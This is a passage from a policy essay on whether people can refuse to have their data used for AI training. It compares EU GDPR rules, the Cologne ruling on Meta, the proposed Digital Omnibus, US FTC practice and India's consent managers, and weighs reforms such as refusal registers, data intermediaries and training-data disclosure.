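The Reddit Data DAO set out to negotiate better terms for Reddit users, and its *Use Cases* named technology giants and financial firms as likely buyers. No Vana pool is publicly known to have sold data to a major AI developer. A signed licence would be a convincing success if the developer had no earlier tie to Vana and could have bought similar data elsewhere. The licence would also have to name the models the developer may train, pay members in money, allow an outside audit and require regular retraining without the data of people who had left. At least one of those terms should be one the developer does not offer to individuals.

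A refusal could be even better evidence. If members rejected an offer and the developer then proposed stricter limits on its use of the data, or let an auditor confirm that it had trained without the data, the pool would have changed what the developer did. In each of the three votes described here, about 99% voted yes. The offers may have been good, or people who dislike AI training may not join a pool created to sell data for it. No developer is known to have improved an offer because a Vana pool turned it down.

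## Whether the law makes developers ask

A developer can ignore a data union's refusal if it may lawfully train on similar data without anyone's agreement. Likewise, Maria Ortiz can stop a developer from opening the files in her pod, but her refusal affects copies on other companies' servers only if it has some legal force. The rules differ between the EU, the United States and India, but none of them always requires developers to ask.

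### Consent is one of six legal grounds in the EU

Under the GDPR, consent is one of six grounds a company can rely on to use personal data, and the company needs explicit consent only in particular cases, such as some uses of health data. Many AI developers rely on legitimate interest instead. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explained how that ground applies to AI. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) stresses that the GDPR does not rank the six grounds, so a developer doesn't have to try consent first. Press reports sometimes get this wrong. For example, Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, says the GDPR "requires explicit consent to use personal data".

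A company that relies on legitimate interest has to pass a three-part test. Suppose the translation developer wants to train on posts that Maria wrote on a public beekeeping forum. First, the developer's interest must be lawful, precisely stated and real. Building a translation model should easily qualify. The EDPB gives developing a chatbot as an example of a legitimate interest, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate.

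Training on her posts must also be necessary. The developer has to consider whether it could achieve its purpose less intrusively, for instance with anonymous text or fewer posts.

Finally, Maria's interests and rights must not outweigh the developer's. Much depends on what she could reasonably expect. The EDPB would look at whether her posts were public, what privacy settings the forum offered, whether she has any relationship with the developer, and whether she knows the posts are online. A developer that would otherwise fail this test can add safeguards. *AI development meets GDPR*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, highlights one example from the opinion, an unconditional opt-out available from the start.

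A pod could matter at this last stage. If Maria publishes a clear, machine-readable refusal, a developer will struggle to argue that she expected it to train on her posts. But her refusal would be only one factor, and the developer weighs the factors itself, usually long before a regulator reviews the decision.

Even if the developer passes the test, Maria has a right to object, but she has to give reasons connected with her own situation, and the developer may continue if it shows compelling grounds that override hers. The right is absolute only for direct marketing. The GDPR already lets people object by automated means, so her pod could send objections for her, but identical messages sent for a thousand people would be unlikely to describe each person's situation. Some companies ask for less than the law allows. Cole describes Instagram users in the UK and EU who had to explain why they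 objected to Meta's AI training, and whose objections Meta then approved.

If a developer trains a model unlawfully, regulators can choose any proportionate remedy. However, if the developer then makes the model anonymous, the EDPB considers that the earlier breach should not affect the lawfulness of running it. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of someone extracting a person's data from it, whether by examining the weights or by asking it questions, is insignificant. That is a demanding standard, since researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten postcodes from models.

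Regulators have not enforced these rules much so far. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million after finding that the company's contract with ChatGPT users could not justify training on their conversations. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, according to CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026). CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla were among the members that supported the report.

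### The Cologne ruling on Meta

Meta planned to start training on EU adults' public posts on 27 May 2025. Ireland's data protection regulator, the lead regulator for Meta, published a list of safeguards the company had added since an earlier plan. In *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, Barczentewicz took this to mean the regulator would not object. A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training, but the court refused on 23 May.

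The court found that Meta had a legitimate interest in developing AI and no less intrusive way to do it that would work as well, because nobody could fully anonymise so much text. It acknowledged that the training would affect a great many people, including children and people without accounts. But it weighed this against Meta's plan to use only public posts, which search engines could find anyway, and to leave out direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. Meta had also told users about the plan, and they could object or make their posts private. The court rejected a separate argument under the Digital Markets Act, reasoning that Meta would not be combining data about individual users from different services.

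The ruling favors developers, but it came from urgent proceedings, in which the court examined the case only briefly. Other courts may disagree. The reasoning also depends heavily on the posts being public, so it gives little support to training on private chats.

People mentioned in someone else's posts have the least control. Suppose Bob writes publicly that his sister Ann has a heart condition. She can't make his post private. The GDPR restricts the use of health data, but the court held that for third parties the restriction applied only once they asked for their data to be removed, so Ann would first have to find the post.

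### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One clause would add AI training to the GDPR as a possible legitimate interest. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed on their own position, which keeps a version of the clause. The comparison below draws on CERRE for the Commission's text and on Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, for the Council's.

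| | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for AI training | Legitimate interest, "where appropriate" | Legitimate interest |
| Weighing of interests | Still required | Still required |
| Right to object | Unconditional | The ordinary right in Article 21 |
| Health and other sensitive data | Exception for data left in a training set by accident | The same idea: developers must delete what they find, or keep it out of the model's answers if they can't |
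| Browser signals for cookie choices | Websites must obey them | Removed |

The third row matters most to anyone with a pod. Under the Commission's text, a developer would have had to stop if Maria's pod sent a "no" without reasons, but under the Council's, the developer could ask for her reasons and dispute them.

Member states took a long time to agree. In April 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that they had explicitly rejected the clause. By September it was back in a leaked draft from Ireland, which chaired the talks. *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by European teachers' unions (ETUCE), urged governments to vote it down. Spain wanted companies to justify any use of real personal data, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). Bulgaria, Latvia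 and Estonia objected that the GDPR should not single out one technology.

*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final position. Germany's main complaint was that the text protected trade secrets too weakly, so its vote was not a defence of opt-in.

The European Parliament expects to settle its position on the Digital Omnibus in February 2027 and cannot negotiate with the Council until it does. The two members leading the work disagree sharply. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rules out compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla, from the centre-right, argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. In early October they were still working through more than 1,500 amendments. Their joint draft from June adds new rules on data intermediaries, according to MLex's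 *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). As of 17 November, the news site netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus* listed no vote by Parliament, so the existing rules still apply.

### Would the clause weaken people's rights?

Supporters argue that the proposal would put into law what regulators already accept. Michael McGrath, the EU's justice commissioner, made this point when he presented it, according to RTÉ's *EU Commission proposes simplification of digital rules*. A law would still be more useful to developers than an opinion that each national regulator has to interpret. Arnal notes in *AI at Risk in the EU* that Britain and the EU have broadly the same data protection law, yet British regulators quickly let Meta train on public posts while companies in the EU waited months for the EDPB.

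CERRE adds that legal uncertainty acts as an extra cost, which a large company can absorb but a start-up may not be able to. It also expects users to benefit, because models trained on more varied data should be less biased and work better for people whom older datasets left out. But it criticises the Commission's draft for using the vague words "where appropriate" and for still letting individual countries require consent.

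The EDPB agrees that developers may sometimes rely on legitimate interest, so it thinks the clause is unnecessary. It took this view jointly with the regulator for the EU's own institutions in *Digital Omnibus*, a February 2026 statement.

The Austrian privacy group noyb, led by the lawyer Max Schrems, goes much further. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the Council's position "digital expropriation". noyb says the text would make almost any use of personal data lawful if it happened "in the context of AI", including the use of old chats and posts, and of data about people who had never been customers of an AI company. It dismisses the safeguards because the articles they cite already apply. It also expects the largest American companies to gain most, since few European firms have comparable data or money.

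The claim in noyb's *Digital Omnibus* that training would become automatically lawful seems too strong. Cornelißen points out that interests would still have to be weighed, because this is part of the legal ground the clause refers to. When the regulators commented on the Commission's version, *Digital Omnibus* itself reported that companies would still need to carry out the three-part test. But lawmakers would have named the developer's interest with approval, so a cautious regulator would probably think harder before ruling against the developer.

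Both sides have a point about who would benefit. Clearer rules would save a European start-up some legal fees, but it still wouldn't have twenty years of Facebook posts to train on, as Meta does.

### American companies have to keep their promises

The United States has no general federal privacy law that requires a company to have a legal ground for using personal data. For most adults, whether a company can use their data depends on its terms of service. If a chatbot's terms allow training from the day someone signs up, the company usually needs no further agreement.

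Changing the terms later is riskier. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive practices, warned in February 2024 that a company might break the law if it began using people's data for AI training and told them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. The FTC had applied the same principle in a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, the seller of Hooked on Phonics, which had promised not to share customers' details, then rented them out and rewrote its privacy policy to allow this.

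The FTC can also order companies to delete models built with people's data. Everalbum, a photo storage company, misled users about its face recognition feature and used some of their photos to develop the technology. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete the models it had built with those photos. Such an order does much more for people than deleting the photos alone would, but it depends on the company having broken a promise. A company that announces its plans clearly and gives users a choice, as Anthropic did in 2025, is much less likely to face one.

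About 20 US states have general privacy laws. These laws typically let people opt out of the sale of their data and of its use for targeted advertising, and many require consent for sensitive data or for uses that don't fit the purposes a company first disclosed. They rarely give people a specific right to refuse training by the company that already holds their data. Most also exclude information that people have made public, so they offer little protection from scraping. In California, someone could stop a chatbot company from selling their private conversations to another developer, but that opt-out would not stop the company from training on those conversations itself.

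Children get stronger protection. The FTC's 2025 revision of its children's privacy rules made clear that a service aimed at under-13s needs separate permission from a parent before it gives a child's data to another company for AI training. American regulators are therefore willing to require opt-in for training, at least when the data belongs to a group they consider vulnerable and goes to another company.

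### India's consent managers

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 comes closest to giving data intermediaries an official role in consent. It creates consent managers, companies through which people can give, review and withdraw permission for many services in one place. A consent manager must register with a new Data Protection Board, act in its users' interests and be unable to read the data that passes through it. Consent managers resemble the Account Aggregators that already handle permissions for bank records, but they cover the whole economy.

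Such permissions would also matter more under the act than in Europe, because the act has no general ground of legitimate interest. A company needs consent unless one of a few exceptions applies, and consent is valid only for the data that the stated purpose requires. If someone in Pune used a chatbot for recipes, the company would normally have to ask before training on the chats, and the user could refuse through a consent manager.

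Consent managers do not yet work this way. Under the timetable the government published in November 2025, they could begin to register in November 2026, but the main duties on companies start only in May 2027. Until then, a registered manager could collect people's refusals but would have little law to enforce them with.

The act also leaves out personal data that people have made public themselves. A developer that scraped Maria's forum posts in India would not need permission, and the same is true in most American states. People who withdraw consent can stop future use of their data, but earlier training remains lawful. India could show within a few years whether ordinary people will use an intermediary to manage consent when the law requires companies to ask, but it will provide little evidence about data scraped from the web.

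### Four changes that would give a refusal force

The standard objection to requiring permission, that nobody can get consent from everyone on the web, is strong against some changes in the law but almost irrelevant to others.

Mandatory opt-in would be the hardest legal change to carry out, at least for scraped text. To ask everyone named on billions of pages, a developer would have to identify them and find their contact details, which would mean collecting more personal data than it needed for training. Even a developer with unlimited money couldn't ask people who had died or whom it couldn't tell apart from thousands of others with the same name.

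But the objection doesn't apply to a company's own users. CERRE calls consent "clearly impracticable" in discussing the Italian case about ChatGPT users' conversations, yet OpenAI could turn its existing training setting off by default. If only 10% of a service's 100 million users turned it on, and each had written 200,000 tokens, the company could train on 2 trillion tokens from people who had agreed. Those users wouldn't be a representative sample, which might make the model worse for everyone else, but the company could address this by paying some users to take part.

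A duty to honour machine-readable refusals would suit the scraped web better, because it doesn't require developers to contact anyone. EU copyright law already works roughly like this. *Building Sustainable Data Ecosystems for Generative AI* (Aplin, Arisi and Delacroix, 2026) explains that rights holders can opt out of commercial text and data mining. That helps the newspaper that published an article about Maria, but not Maria. She would need a signal tied to her rather than to the page, such as an entry in a public register of people who refuse training.

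Developers would object that matching billions of pages against such a register would be slow and error-prone. Suppose a developer has 10 billion pages, and one in 10,000 mentions someone on the register. If its software also wrongly flags 1% of the other pages, it will discard about 100 million pages by mistake to remove the 1 million that mention someone on the register. That is about 1% of the text, and losing it would hardly affect a general model. Because each person's data adds so little, individuals have little bargaining power, but the developer also loses little by respecting a refusal.

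A register would miss people who appear under nicknames, and mistaken deletions could be especially harmful for languages with little text. It would need an exception for politicians, who should not be able to remove themselves from a model's knowledge of history. The register would also be a target for thieves, although it could store scrambled identifiers instead of names.

Browser signals are a more modest version of the idea. The EDPB supported the ones in the Digital Omnibus, while CERRE doubted that they would express informed choices and warned that they could give browser makers more power. CERRE's doubt applies more to standing consent than to standing refusal, since the GDPR requires consent to be specific and informed but sets no such standard for refusal. California is moving in the opposite direction from the Council. Businesses there must already treat a browser signal as a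 refusal to have personal data sold, and browsers must offer one from January 2027. Extending that signal to cover AI training would be a small legal change.

Letting intermediaries exercise people's rights for them would solve a different problem, the time it takes to refuse, and the size of the web strengthens the case for doing so. Aplin and colleagues doubt that individuals can find every use of their work, learn how each company's opt-out works and pay to enforce it. They want governments to clarify the law on collective negotiation and to test data trusts in particular sectors. California already lets people appoint an agent to make privacy requests. Its residents can also use a state website to send a single deletion request to every registered data broker, and brokers have had to check the site at least every 45 days since August 2026.

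An intermediary's power depends on the rights it exercises, however. If EU law gives people only the ordinary right to object, a cooperative could send 50,000 objections in an afternoon and the developer could dispute each one. The Omnibus might also restrict the GDPR's right of access, which Uber drivers have used to get evidence for employment disputes. The Council wants to make it easier for companies to refuse requests they consider unfounded or excessive. The EDPB opposes treating a request as abuse merely because the person wants the data for a purpose other than privacy. A cooperative that planned to use mass requests in bargaining would need lawmakers to accept the EDPB's view.

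Disclosing training data avoids the objection, because a developer can describe what it used without asking anyone. The EU's AI Act already requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, including the main websites they scraped, and California has had a similar law since January 2026. Maria could learn from these summaries that a developer had scraped her beekeeping forum, but not whether it had used her posts. She would need a searchable list of fingerprints or an auditor to find that out. Disclosure doesn't give her a right to refuse, but without it, a developer could promise to obey a register of refusals and never check the register.
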